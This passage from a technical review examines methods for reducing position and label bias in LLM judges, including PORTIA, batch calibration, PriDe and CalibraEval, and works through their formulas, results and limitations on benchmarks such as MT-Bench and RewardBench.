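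*Split and Merge* includes neither control. Its comparison of different values of k lists k = 1, the unsplit prompt, but gives no result for it. Its ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) drops either the cut by length or the cut by content, and both cuts help. But dropping a cut also drops the attempt that goes with it, so the effect of the cut can't be separated from the effect of the extra attempt. The ablation also counts only the inconsistent pairs that became consistent, and almost any change to a prompt would make some of those consistent.

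The best evidence that retrying alone doesn't explain the improvement is the comparison of k = 2 with k = 3. Both settings allow two attempts, but k = 3 fixed 66.7% of inconsistent pairs, compared with 53.3% for k = 2. The test covered one judge and 80 questions, so the difference amounts to only a few pairs.

### Agreement with people

To check the verdicts against human judgment, the researchers asked five experts to compare GPT-3.5's and Claude-v1's answers to 80 questions, and took the majority view on each.

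| Judge | Human agreement before | With PORTIA | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.00% | 65.00% | +4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.00% | 63.75% | +7 |
| Qwen | 35.00% | 35.00% | 0 |
| ChatGLM2 | 16.25% | 17.50% | +1 |
| Claude 2 | 6.25% | 47.50% | +33 |

GPT-3.5 with PORTIA outperformed GPT-4 without it by three questions out of 80. The claim that PORTIA lets a cheap judge match an expensive one rests on this result, but the difference is too small to establish it.

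The way agreement with people was measured is also a problem. Claude 2 at first agreed with people on 5 of 80 questions, much worse than guessing, probably because a pair counted as a disagreement whenever the judge's two verdicts differed. The researchers state this rule for a related measure, agreement with GPT-4, on which GPT-3.5 rose from 82.50% to 88.59%. Under such a rule, human agreement rises almost automatically with consistency. The random guesser would score 25% with one attempt and 37.5% with two, without learning anything about the answers. Claude 2's gain of 33 questions therefore mainly shows that it began to give usable verdicts.

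Across all eight pairs of models, PORTIA raised the relation-based consistency of Qwen by 15 points and ChatGLM2 by 23. But on these 80 questions, Qwen agreed with people no more often than before, and ChatGLM2 agreed on only one more question. If their consistency rose on these questions too, the extra consistent verdicts were mostly wrong or replaced right ones. PORTIA seems to have made these two judges more consistent without making them noticeably more accurate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have gained some accuracy, but the study gives no consistency rates for the 80 questions, so that gain can't be estimated separately.

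The researchers also compare GPT-4's 65.0% with the 62.5% that Wang and colleagues reached with sampling and order averaging. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different answers and annotators, and the order-averaging study started lower and gained more. A fair test would run both methods on the same answers and labels.

The human labels give some evidence against counting inconsistent pairs as ties. Experts called only 11.25% of the pairs ties, and the researchers found no significant link between those ties and the pairs a judge was inconsistent on (p = 0.73). With only about nine ties in 80 pairs, the test could have missed a moderate link. Still, the rule would have turned 63.59% of Llama 2's comparisons into ties, a far larger share than the experts found.

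### What PORTIA leaves alone

The researchers chose to address only position bias. They considered length bias too vaguely defined, noting that people also tend to prefer longer answers. They also pointed out that self-preference does not appear in every model.

PORTIA has no mechanism that would reduce length bias. If one answer is twice as long as the other, cutting both into three equal parts leaves each of its segments about twice as long as the one it is compared with. PORTIA fixed 51% of GPT-3.5's inconsistent verdicts when the answers differed in length by under 300 characters, and 70% when they differed by between 1,200 and 1,500. The judge may have settled on the longer answer when the gap was larger, or larger gaps in length may have come with clearer differences in quality. The results do not record which answer won.

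In another test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten its own answers to about an eighth of their length, then compared the short versions with full answers. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged all 80 questions consistently, so there were no inconsistencies for PORTIA to correct. The researchers conclude that position bias is not a concern here, and they connect the result to earlier findings that LLM judges give longer answers higher scores. The test does not show whether the shortened answers were actually worse.

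*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) later retested PORTIA on five datasets. PORTIA lowered the main judge's position-related error on all five and its length-related error on four, but raised the length-related error on MT-Bench.

Splitting the answers should also leave self-preference in place, because each segment keeps the wording and style of the model that wrote it. At least three of the eight pairs of models included GPT-4, which was also one of the judges, but the experiments did not measure whether it favored its own answers.

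The researchers explicitly exclude judges that cannot assess the content. A judge that cannot follow a proof may become more consistent when it sees the steps side by side, but the procedure does not supply the knowledge it lacks. PORTIA also does not help when a judge will not give a verdict. GPT-3.5 often refused on roleplay questions regardless of how the answers were split, and Llama 2 returned blank lines or asked the user to proceed with the evaluation.

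## Subtracting the average label preference: batch calibration

Order averaging and PORTIA need at least two calls to the judge for each pair. Batch calibration needs only one because it estimates the judge's preference for a slot or label from its probabilities on many pairs. The method comes from research on few-shot classification, in which a language model labels a text using a few labelled examples in its prompt.

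### Two earlier methods

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that a small version of GPT-3 classified film reviews with 54.3% to 93.4% accuracy, depending on the order of the examples in the prompt. The examples usually shifted all the model's probabilities toward one label. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

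Finding the best threshold this way takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without labels by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". In one case the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that the label received on the empty input:

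score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A")

The prediction is the label y with the highest score. The experiments used the average of the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder token.

The subject of a dataset can also bias the model. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J, an open model, random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral. It had no preference. When the words came from a hate-speech dataset, it put 95% on "hate", even though they were in random order. Domain-context calibration therefore makes nonsense texts out of the dataset's own words, each as long as an average item, and averages the label probabilities over 20 of them. Fei and colleagues divide by this average. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, present the method as a subtraction instead:

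score(y) = p(y | x) − (1/T) × Σₜ p(y | random text t)

Dividing and subtracting move the decision boundary in different ways. Let p₀ and p₁ be the model's outputs for two labels, and b₀ and b₁ the estimated biases. Without a correction, the boundary is the line p₀ = p₁. The two corrections change it to:

dividing: p₀ = p₁ × (b₀ / b₁)

subtracting: p₀ = p₁ + (b₀ − b₁)

Dividing by the bias estimates rotates the decision boundary around the origin, while subtracting them shifts it sideways. For a judge that chooses between "A" and "B", the two methods give the same result if the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, because both boundaries then reduce to p₀ = b₀. Without rescaling, they can disagree when some of the probability goes to other tokens. Suppose the bias estimates are 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and on one item the model gives "A" 0.30 and "B" 0.15. Dividing gives 0.50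 and 0.375, so "A" wins. Subtracting gives −0.30 and −0.25, so "B" wins.

### Why "N/A" misleads when there are two texts

"N/A" is not always neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with it on sentiment tasks pushed the verdicts toward "positive". The problem is worse when the task is to compare two texts. QNLI, for example, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model favored "entailment" (yes). The correction then penalizes "entailment" on real items, where the two texts are not identical. On this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, one of Google's models, from 81.20% to 56.86%. Using random words instead of "N/A" still lowered it to 65.62%.

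If the prompt allows ties, a pairwise judge should call a tie when both answers read "N/A". Suppose it gives "tie" a probability of 0.90 on that pair and each answer 0.05. On a real pair, it gives "tie" 0.60, "A" 0.25 and "B" 0.15. Dividing the real pair's probabilities by those for the "N/A" pair gives 0.67, 5 and 3, so the correction replaces a reasonable tie with a win for A. Without a tie option, the judge must choose between two identical non-answers, and its choice may be a poor guide to how it treats real answers.

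Li and colleagues still compared CalibraEval with both older methods on pairwise judges. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tested contextual calibration on judges that score one text at a time. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, they found that it raised the average rank correlation with human scores on all four of their tasks but lowered the correlation for some models.

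### The procedure

Batch calibration replaces the artificial input with the real ones. It takes a batch of M items and averages the probability of each label:

b(y) = (1/M) × Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ)

It then subtracts the average from each item's probability and picks the label with the largest result:

verdict on xᵢ = the y with the largest p(y | xᵢ) − b(y)

Averaging over the batch should roughly cancel differences in content, leaving the preference that comes from the prompt and the labels. The method needs no human labels, and it adds no extra calls because the model has to process these items anyway.

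If the items arrive over time, a running estimate can replace the fixed average. After n batches with a running average of bₙ(y), a new batch with an average of m(y) gives:

bₙ₊₁(y) = n/(n + 1) × bₙ(y) + 1/(n + 1) × m(y)

If the average probability of "A" is 0.75 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second, the running estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.70. A pair where "A" has a probability of 0.72 would get the verdict "B" in the first batch and "A" in the second. A user who wants comparable verdicts can store the probabilities and apply the final estimate to all of them.

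Some implementations average log-probabilities instead of probabilities. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes batch calibration as subtracting each label's average log-probability. This gives extreme items more weight. For four items with probabilities of 0.999, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "A", the ordinary average puts the threshold at 0.77 and the logarithmic version puts it at 0.92, so the second item changes from "A" to "B".

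Zhou and colleagues also propose a variant with a learned strength, γ:

score(y) = p(y | x) − γ × b(y)

The parameter γ sets the strength of the correction, where 0 leaves the model uncorrected and 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, the threshold for "A" is ½ + γ × (b(A) − ½), where b(A) is the average probability of "A". If b(A) is 0.75 and γ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.625. The researchers tried values of γ from −5 to 5 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a labelled sample. Tuning γ this way raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3% in their test, but it requires labels, which ordinary batch calibration does not.

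### Results on classification tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 classification tasks, with one example per label in the prompt. They repeated each test with five different sets of examples. The table shows the average accuracy before and after the correction, along with the results for five of the tasks.

| Task | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 66.20% → 74.41% | 75.16% → 81.09% |
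| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 81.20% → 82.45% | 64.68% → 87.90% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 50.69% → 61.10% | 51.35% → 64.83% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 66.42% → 70.05% | 73.19% → 70.39% |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 63.91% → 71.48% | 82.57% → 79.56% |
| COPA (which of two causes or effects is likelier?) | 96.40% → 96.40% | 98.60% → 97.00% |

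These gains are in accuracy against correct labels, not just in consistency. But the larger model lost about three points on both MRPC and QQP, possibly because the labels in those datasets are uneven. About two-thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, and a little over a third of QQP's question pairs are equivalent. With labels this uneven, pushing a fairly unbiased model toward an even split would introduce errors. The smaller model gained on both tasks, perhaps because it had more bias to remove.

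None of the 13 tasks involved judging the quality of answers. COPA comes closest in form, since the model picks one of two options. Batch calibration gave no improvement on COPA, but the uncorrected models were already right more than 96% of the time, so they had little room to improve.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studied a classification failure in which a model gives nearly every input the same label. Batch calibration fixed this in almost all cases, while contextual calibration did not.

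### The balance assumption

Suppose a judge compares four pairs of answers and gives "A" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. It picks A every time. The averages are 0.75 for "A" and 0.25 for "B", so batch calibration moves the threshold for "A" from 0.5 to 0.75:

| Probability of "A" | "A" minus 0.75 | "B" minus 0.25 | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.15 | −0.15 | A |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.05 | A |
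| 0.7 | −0.05 | +0.05 | B |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | +0.15 | B |

Whether this helps depends on how the user assigned answers to slots. If the assignment was random, the better answer is equally likely to be in either slot, so an unbiased judge should average about 50% on "A" over many pairs. An average of 75% then suggests a preference for the slot or its label, which the subtraction removes.

Now suppose that the user is comparing a new model with an old one and always puts the new model's answer in slot A. Even if the new model is better on all four pairs, batch calibration would still give the same four verdicts, and so a win rate of 50% instead of the true 100%. Because the probabilities are identical in the two cases, the user needs the record of how the slots were assigned to know whether the correction is right. *DIAL* (2026) makes a similar point about statistical models of judges, where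 the design of the comparisons determines whether the data can identify an order effect.

Random assignment balances the better answers between the two slots only on average. With 100 pairs, the number of better answers in slot A has a standard deviation of 5, and with four pairs the chance of an exact two-two split is only 37.5%. The average probability is also noisy in small batches. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled items were enough on their tasks. But if a judge's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09, over ten pairs and 0.03 over 100.

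Showing every pair in both orders makes the balance exact. Order averaging is the same calculation with a batch of one pair. In the earlier example, the judge gave X 77% when X came first and gave Y 65% when Y came first. The average for the first slot is 71%, which becomes the threshold. X is above it and Y is below it, so X wins in both orders, as it does when the user averages the probabilities. Order averaging estimates a separate threshold for each pair, while batch calibration uses one threshold for all pairs and so needs half as many calls.

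If the correct split is known but uneven, the correction can aim for that split. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, multiply each label's probability by a weight, rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the weights so that the averages match a given split. Aiming for an even split, they raised the average accuracy of FlanT5, a small open model, from 45.2% to 78.5% on one entailment task. The best weights they could find using the correct answers reached 79.4%. Aiming for a known split does not help when each model always has the same slot, because the correct split is then the win rate the user is trying to measure.

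### What a single offset leaves behind

Batch calibration cannot remove a preference for long answers when the longer answer is sometimes in slot A and sometimes in slot B. Suppose a judge sees four pairs of equally good answers, and the first slot raises the probability of "A" from 0.50 to 0.75. Length then adds 0.10 if A is longer and subtracts 0.10 if B is longer. With the longer answer in slot A twice and in slot B twice, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.65. Subtracting their average, 0.75, removes the slot effect but leaves the 0.10 differences due to length, so the judge now picks the longer answer every time.

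The effects of length and style cancel in the average, so the average cannot be used to correct them. A correction for either has to depend on which answer in each pair has the feature. Even then, a judge may prefer long answers because they are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that if each answer's quality is unknown and its length is fixed, pairwise verdicts cannot distinguish a length bias from a difference in quality. Varying the order of the answers does make it possible to estimate a constant slot preference.

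The slot preference may also vary between pairs. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* estimated an offset close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this judge chose the first slot in both orders on 38 pairs and the second slot in both orders on 68. No single offset can correct both groups, because changing it to help one makes the other worse. A single offset suits Claude Haiku 4.5 better, because its slot preference ran almost entirely toward the second slot. Its estimated offset was −2.35 and GPT-4o-mini's was −0.57 (negative values favor the second slot), so an offset measured on one judge should not be used for another.

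Batch calibration can also fail to correct a slot preference. The earlier judge picked the first slot on 80 of 100 prompts, but its average probability is exactly one half, so batch calibration would leave all its verdicts unchanged.

Finally, the method needs a graded output, because a single verdict of "A" or "B" does not show how close the decision was or whether a small shift should change it. If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the user can run the same prompt several times and count the verdicts, but ten runs give a probability only in steps of 0.1 and cost ten times as much. Numerical scores also work. If answers in the first slot average 8.2 points and those in the second average 7.6, a first answer has to lead by more than 0.6 to win.

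### Tests on judges

In *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges with more balanced verdicts agree better with people. They asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase a judging instruction and had Llama-3 8B judge with each version. The wording strongly affected how often the judge picked "A" and how well it agreed with human ratings. Agreement was highest when the judge picked each label about half the time, and fell as the split became more uneven. Like batch calibration, this comparison relies on the pairs being random, so that an unbiased judge would split its verdicts evenly.

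They used this finding to build ZEPO, which searches for a better instruction without human labels. In each round, a language model rewrites the current instruction, the judge applies each new version to a set of unlabelled pairs, and ZEPO keeps the version with the highest fairness. With two labels:

fairness = −|share of "A" verdicts − ½|

A judge that picks "A" 70% of the time scores −0.2, and the best possible score is zero. ZEPO changes the prompt instead of shifting the resulting probabilities, so it can also change which pairs the judge gets right for reasons unrelated to the slot.

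The researchers ranked texts by the judge's preferences and measured the rank correlation with human ratings. Across eight measures of summary quality, ZEPO raised the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. Fairness predicted agreement with people better than a measure based on batch calibration did. Unlike that measure, fairness counts verdicts, so it would detect the judge that picks the first slot 80 times out of 100.

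A coin flip also has perfect fairness, so ZEPO works only if the search includes instructions under which the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and its gains were smaller once the judge saw both orders. On the News Room summaries, Llama-3 8B had these average correlations:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.48 |
| ZEPO | 0.56 |
| Original instruction, both orders averaged | 0.61 |
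| ZEPO, both orders averaged | 0.64 |

Order averaging alone did better than the prompt search alone. Even with averaging, the correlation for coherence on SummEval ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across differently worded instructions with the same meaning.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) tested rebalancing more directly in *LLM Comparative Assessment*. They kept the prompt fixed and moved the threshold until each slot won half the comparisons. This differs slightly from batch calibration, which puts the threshold at the average probability, but both methods use a single correction for all pairs. They compared every SummEval pair in both orders, so an even split was the right target. The table averages their accuracy figures for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

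| Judge | First slot's share of wins before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 37% to 47% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| FlanT5-11B | 13% to 26% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 17% to 68% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 18% to 37% | 66.1% | 69.6% |

Accuracy rose for every judge on all four qualities. FlanT5-11B, which had the strongest overall preference for one slot, gained the most, and FlanT5-3B, which was closest to an even split, gained the least. These results are good evidence that the correction can make verdicts more accurate, at least for older and smaller judges. The benefit was often smaller when the researchers combined the wins from both orders into a ranking. Averaged over several datasets, rank correlation rose by 3.8 points out of 100 for FlanT5-11B, but by only 0.2 to 1.2 points for the other three.

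The correction is most useful when the judge sees each pair only once. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested this with a method that estimates the difference in quality between two texts as:

difference = α × (p − β)

Here p is the probability that the first text is better, and α sets the scale. The average difference between randomly chosen texts should be zero, so β must equal the average of p, which is the same offset batch calibration uses. The average of p was 0.78 for Llama2-7B, which improved a lot after the correction, and 0.51 for Mistral-7B, which barely changed.

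The researchers then compared the corrected single-order method with showing each pair in both orders, using the same number of calls for each. The two performed about equally well, but the single-order method often did better when there were few calls, because it could cover more pairs.

A more recent method estimates the offset together with the quality of the models being compared. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, model the log-odds that judge k picks the answer in slot A as:

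log-odds = γₖ × (s_A − s_B) + βₖ + λₖ × L + φₖ × F

The s terms are the overall scores of the two models, γₖ is how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality, and βₖ is the judge's constant slot preference. L compares the lengths of the two answers. F indicates which answer comes from the judge's own model family, if exactly one does. Length and family need their own terms because L and F change sign when the answers swap places, while βₖ stays the same.

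Including the slot term lowered the prediction error (log loss) on unseen comparisons by 14% to 23% on four datasets. This error measures how well the model predicts the judge's verdicts, not whether those verdicts are right. On MT-Bench, the adjustment moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 and the resulting ranking matched the one from human votes, which is some evidence that the adjustment improved accuracy.

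OSCAR also quantifies how far a strong slot preference pulls averaged probabilities toward one half. Let D be the judge's rate of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its rate of picking the second. For answers close in quality, averaging the probabilities leaves only a fraction 1 − D² of the judge's response to quality. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so averaging leaves 36% of its response. Estimating the offset in log-odds avoids this loss.

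Removing the offset helps only if the judge responds to quality. In Liu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was shown pairs of answers in both orders and picked the first answer more than 99% of the time. On a separate set of prompts, its estimated response to quality was zero after they adjusted for position.

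## Learning a correction from swapped prompts: PriDe and CalibraEval

Batch calibration can go wrong when the better answers are not evenly split between the slots. PriDe, from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, creates an even split by showing the model a small sample of items in several orders. It then applies the resulting correction to the remaining items, which the model sees only once. CalibraEval, from Li and colleagues, also learns from rearranged prompts but fits a curve instead of a single offset.

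### PriDe

PriDe assumes that the probability of each label is the product of a prior for the label and a preference for the answer that carries it:

P(label) = prior(label) × preference(answer under that label) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If every answer appears equally often under every label, the answers add the same amount to each label's average, so only the prior can make the averages differ:

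prior(label) = softmax(average of log P(label) over the orders)

Softmax exponentiates the averages and rescales them to sum to one. A pair of answers needs both possible orders. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but PriDe uses only four, shifting every option by one place each time.

In the earlier pair, the judge gave "A" 77% when X came first and 65% when Y came first. The prior is therefore 0.71 for "A" and 0.29 for "B". Dividing the first order's probabilities by these priors gives about 1.08 for "A" and 0.80 for "B", which rescale to 57% and 43%. The second order also gives X 57%. For a single pair, this method gives the same result as averaging X's log-odds across the two orders.

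PriDe averages the prior over the sample, typically 5% of the items, and divides the probabilities on all other items by that average. Reusing the prior this way cuts a pairwise judge's calls from two per pair to 1.05. Unlike batch calibration, PriDe also works when a new model's answers are always in slot A, because the sample includes the swapped version of each pair.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The estimated prior was nearly the same whether they used 2% or 20% of the items. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong. A prior estimated on one subject also reduced the bias on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

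### Why CalibraEval uses a curve

Dividing by a prior shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair. Li and colleagues doubt that the bias is this regular. For example, the label might affect the judgment when the answers are close in quality but not when one is clearly better. They look for a function g that converts the judge's probability into a corrected one, without modelling the bias itself. They assume only that g preserves order, so if the judge gives "A" a higher probability on one pair than on another, the corrected probability is never lower.

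To find g, they rearrange the labels and the answers separately:

| Layout | First slot | Second slot | Change for answer X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A: answer X | B: answer Y | None |
| 1 | B: answer Y | A: answer X | New slot |
| 2 | A: answer Y | B: answer X | New slot and new label |
| 3 | B: answer X | A: answer Y | New label |

Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the judge's probability of "A" in layouts 0, 1 and 2. An unbiased judge would have s₀ = s₁ = 1 − s₂. Layout 3 would only repeat this condition, so the method leaves it out. CalibraEval chooses g to minimize the following sum over a sample of pairs:

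Σ [g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first term penalizes a preference for the label "A" regardless of which answer carries it. The second penalizes a change in the probability when X moves to the other slot but keeps its label. Both terms would be zero if g turned every probability into 0.5, but the output would then be useless because it would no longer show which answer the judge prefers. The third term prevents this by rewarding a gap between g(s₀) and g(s₂). Li and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.5.

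No term depends on the correct verdict, so a judge that always picks the longer answer with full confidence gets −0.5, the best possible score, on every pair. The third term also rewards extreme outputs whether or not they are right, so a corrected value of 0.9 does not mean the verdict has a 90% chance of being correct.

### Fitting the curve to one pair

Suppose s₀ is 0.77, s₁ is 0.69 and s₂ is 0.65. The judge outputs "A" every time, so it picks X in the first two layouts and Y in the third. Without a correction, the objective is 0.18.

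CalibraEval sorts the probabilities from the sample, adds 0 and 1 at the ends, and gives each point z a parameter d. The corrected value at the k-th point is:

g(zₖ) = (sum of exp(d) up to point k) / (sum of exp(d) over all points)

Every exponential is positive, so g always rises. Each d starts at the value of its own z, and gradient descent then adjusts them in small steps that lower the objective. The last row below shows a better curve that it could reach:

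| Judge's probability of "A" | 0 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting curve | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Better curve | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.12 |

With the better curve, the judge picks X in all three layouts. If this were the only pair, the descent would keep pushing the three values toward 0, 1 and 1. A real sample contains many pairs that favor different curves, so the fitted curve is a compromise among them.

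(The derivative printed in the paper has an error. It omits the third term for s₀ and reverses its sign for s₂, which would pull the two values together instead of apart. Anyone reimplementing the method should differentiate the objective directly.)

In the last step, CalibraEval extends the curve to probabilities that were not in the sample using isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to a set of points. The fitted points already rise, so the regression mainly fills the gaps between them. A new pair with a probability of 0.67, halfway between 0.65 and 0.69, is corrected to about 0.48, so the verdict is "B".

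### What the curve can change

Because g only rises, it crosses one half at a single point, so for verdicts the curve is equivalent to a new threshold. CalibraEval fits a separate curve for each label, but the verdict still changes at only one probability. Batch calibration sets the threshold at the average probability, and PriDe sets it at the prior. The shape of CalibraEval's curve matters mainly when the user needs graded outputs.

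The results fit this. With Llama-3-8B on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, CalibraEval's ICC(2,k) was 86.5% and PriDe's was 72.7%. The two methods were much closer on Fleiss's kappa, which uses only the verdicts and not the graded outputs: CalibraEval scored 30.3 and PriDe 27.7 (multiplied by 100, as in the paper).

A single threshold also can't remove a pure preference for the first slot when the labels move between slots. Suppose such a judge gives "A" a probability of 77% in layout 0, 35% in layout 1 and 65% in layout 2. To pick X each time, the threshold would have to be both below 35% and above 65%. This matters less in ordinary use, where "A" always comes first and the preferences for the label and the slot combine into a single preference.

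### Consistency and accuracy

Li and colleagues tested six judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, 3,355 from MT-Bench and 1,998 from PreferenceBench. Kappa here measures consistency, and accuracy excludes the pairs that people called ties. The table averages the three datasets:

| Judge | Kappa: original | PriDe | CalibraEval | Accuracy: original | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
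| Llama-3-8B | 31.14 | 37.35 | 39.16 | 72.10% | 73.47% | 74.24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.55 | 23.73 | 27.61 | 70.03% | 70.46% | 71.20% |
| Qwen-14B | 28.72 | 30.17 | 35.66 | 69.81% | 70.98% | 72.26% |
| Qwen-72B | 77.47 | 77.86 | 79.98 | 86.21% | 86.25% | 86.67% |
| ChatGPT | 40.65 | 43.97 | 45.75 | 74.52% | 74.97% | 75.36% |
| GPT-4o | 78.14 | 77.54 | 78.53 | 87.35% | 87.32% | 87.44% |

(The paper gives ChatGPT's original average accuracy as 74.70%, but its three results average 74.52%.)

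CalibraEval raised both measures for every judge, but the accuracy gains were small, and close to zero for GPT-4o. CalibraEval was 0.1 to 1.3 points more accurate than PriDe.

After the correction, ChatGPT's kappa on RewardBench rose from 20.08 to 32.02, while its accuracy rose only from 65.27% to 67.13%. If it chose each answer about equally often, those kappas mean that two layouts gave the same verdict on 60% of pairs before the correction and 66% after. An inconsistent pair already counts as half right, because one of its two verdicts is correct, so making another 6% of pairs consistent can add at most 3 points of accuracy. The gain of 1.9 points suggests that about four in five of the newly consistent verdicts were right. This is a rough estimate that assumes the other verdicts stayed the same, but it suggests that the correction made ChatGPT more accurate as well as more consistent.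 Its verdicts still differed between layouts on about a third of pairs.

Consistency can also improve with almost no gain in accuracy. When Li and colleagues dropped the second term of the objective, ChatGPT's kappa on RewardBench still rose to 26.78, but its accuracy reached only 65.33%. Dropping the first term instead gave a kappa of 27.38 and an accuracy of 66.04%.

### The baselines

Telling the judges to avoid bias lowered the average kappa of five of the six. Qwen-14B's fell from 28.72 to 15.88. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, became more consistent by less than one point.

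Contextual calibration, which measures the bias on "N/A" inputs, lowered the average kappa of all six. On RewardBench, Qwen-14B's kappa fell from 19.69 to −1.62, so its verdicts agreed across layouts slightly less often than chance would predict. Its accuracy fell much less, from 63.14% to 60.21%. For Llama-3-8B, average kappa fell by almost six points while accuracy stayed at 72.1%.

Domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the dataset, helped the three smallest open models and hurt the other three judges. It sometimes beat CalibraEval, as on MT-Bench, where it raised Qwen-14B's kappa to 25.51, compared with 17.68 for CalibraEval.

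The comparison leaves out order averaging, the most obvious alternative. In the main experiment, CalibraEval fit its curve on every test pair, which took three calls per pair, while order averaging takes two. CalibraEval needs fewer calls only if it fits the curve on a small sample. For ChatGPT, a 10% sample achieved more than 85% of the full improvement, which would reduce the average to 1.2 calls per pair.

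### Where the gains shrink

CalibraEval worked with four prompts and with labels such as "X" and "Y" or "Alice" and "Bob". But when Li and colleagues added one to three example judgments to the prompt, the judges became more consistent even without correction, and both PriDe and CalibraEval helped less. The researchers suggest that the examples introduce their own biases, and see more potential for these corrections in prompts without examples.

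Both methods address only selection bias, so, like order averaging, they leave length bias in place. Li and colleagues argue that their datasets limit the influence of other biases because the answers in the two slots have almost the same average length. But randomly ordering the answers would make these averages similar even if the judge picked the longer answer in every pair.

### Judges with hidden probabilities

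Even an interface that returns token probabilities may return them only for the most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial interface that returns only the top 20. If a verdict isn't among them, the user doesn't know its probability.

GPT-3.5 returned no probabilities, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt and used each label's share as an estimate of its probability. If the true probability is 70%, an estimate based on 100 answers has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A label that never appears has a share of zero, which has no logarithm, so the user has to add a small constant before estimating a prior. PriDe also needs probabilities for the pairs outside the sample used to estimate the prior, so it is no longer cheaper than order averaging.

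Xu and colleagues estimate the slot preference from the verdicts alone, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that, like OSCAR, combines a quality score for each item with a constant slot preference. This corrects the ranking of the items instead of each individual verdict. It can also make the ranking less accurate when the judge has no bias. With a simulated unbiased judge, a version that also estimated length bias found 79% of the top items, compared with 86% for the ordinary model. *DIAL* also estimates order effects from verdicts, using several judges, and then aligns the result with a limited number of human comparisons.

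### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before answering is harder to correct by adjusting its label probabilities, because its reasoning has often determined the verdict before it writes the label. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities on RewardBench was 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 when it explained itself first. If the probability of "A" is 0.999, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.71 does not change the verdict, even if the order of the answers influenced the reasoning. Some models cannot skip the reasoning. In *SLMJury* (2026), such models used up a ten-token limit before giving a verdict.

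Where the user can switch reasoning off, the effect on accuracy depends on the judge. When the judges chose between two answers and the researchers used the full probabilities, switching reasoning off raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lowered it from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.6 points on RewardBench and 3.5 on MT-Bench.

The user could instead keep the reasoning and run the judge several times, since different lines of reasoning can end in different verdicts. The runs would have to cover both orders, because repeated sampling alone does not remove the bias. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that the variance of a judge's rankings kept falling with more sampling, but some bias remained.

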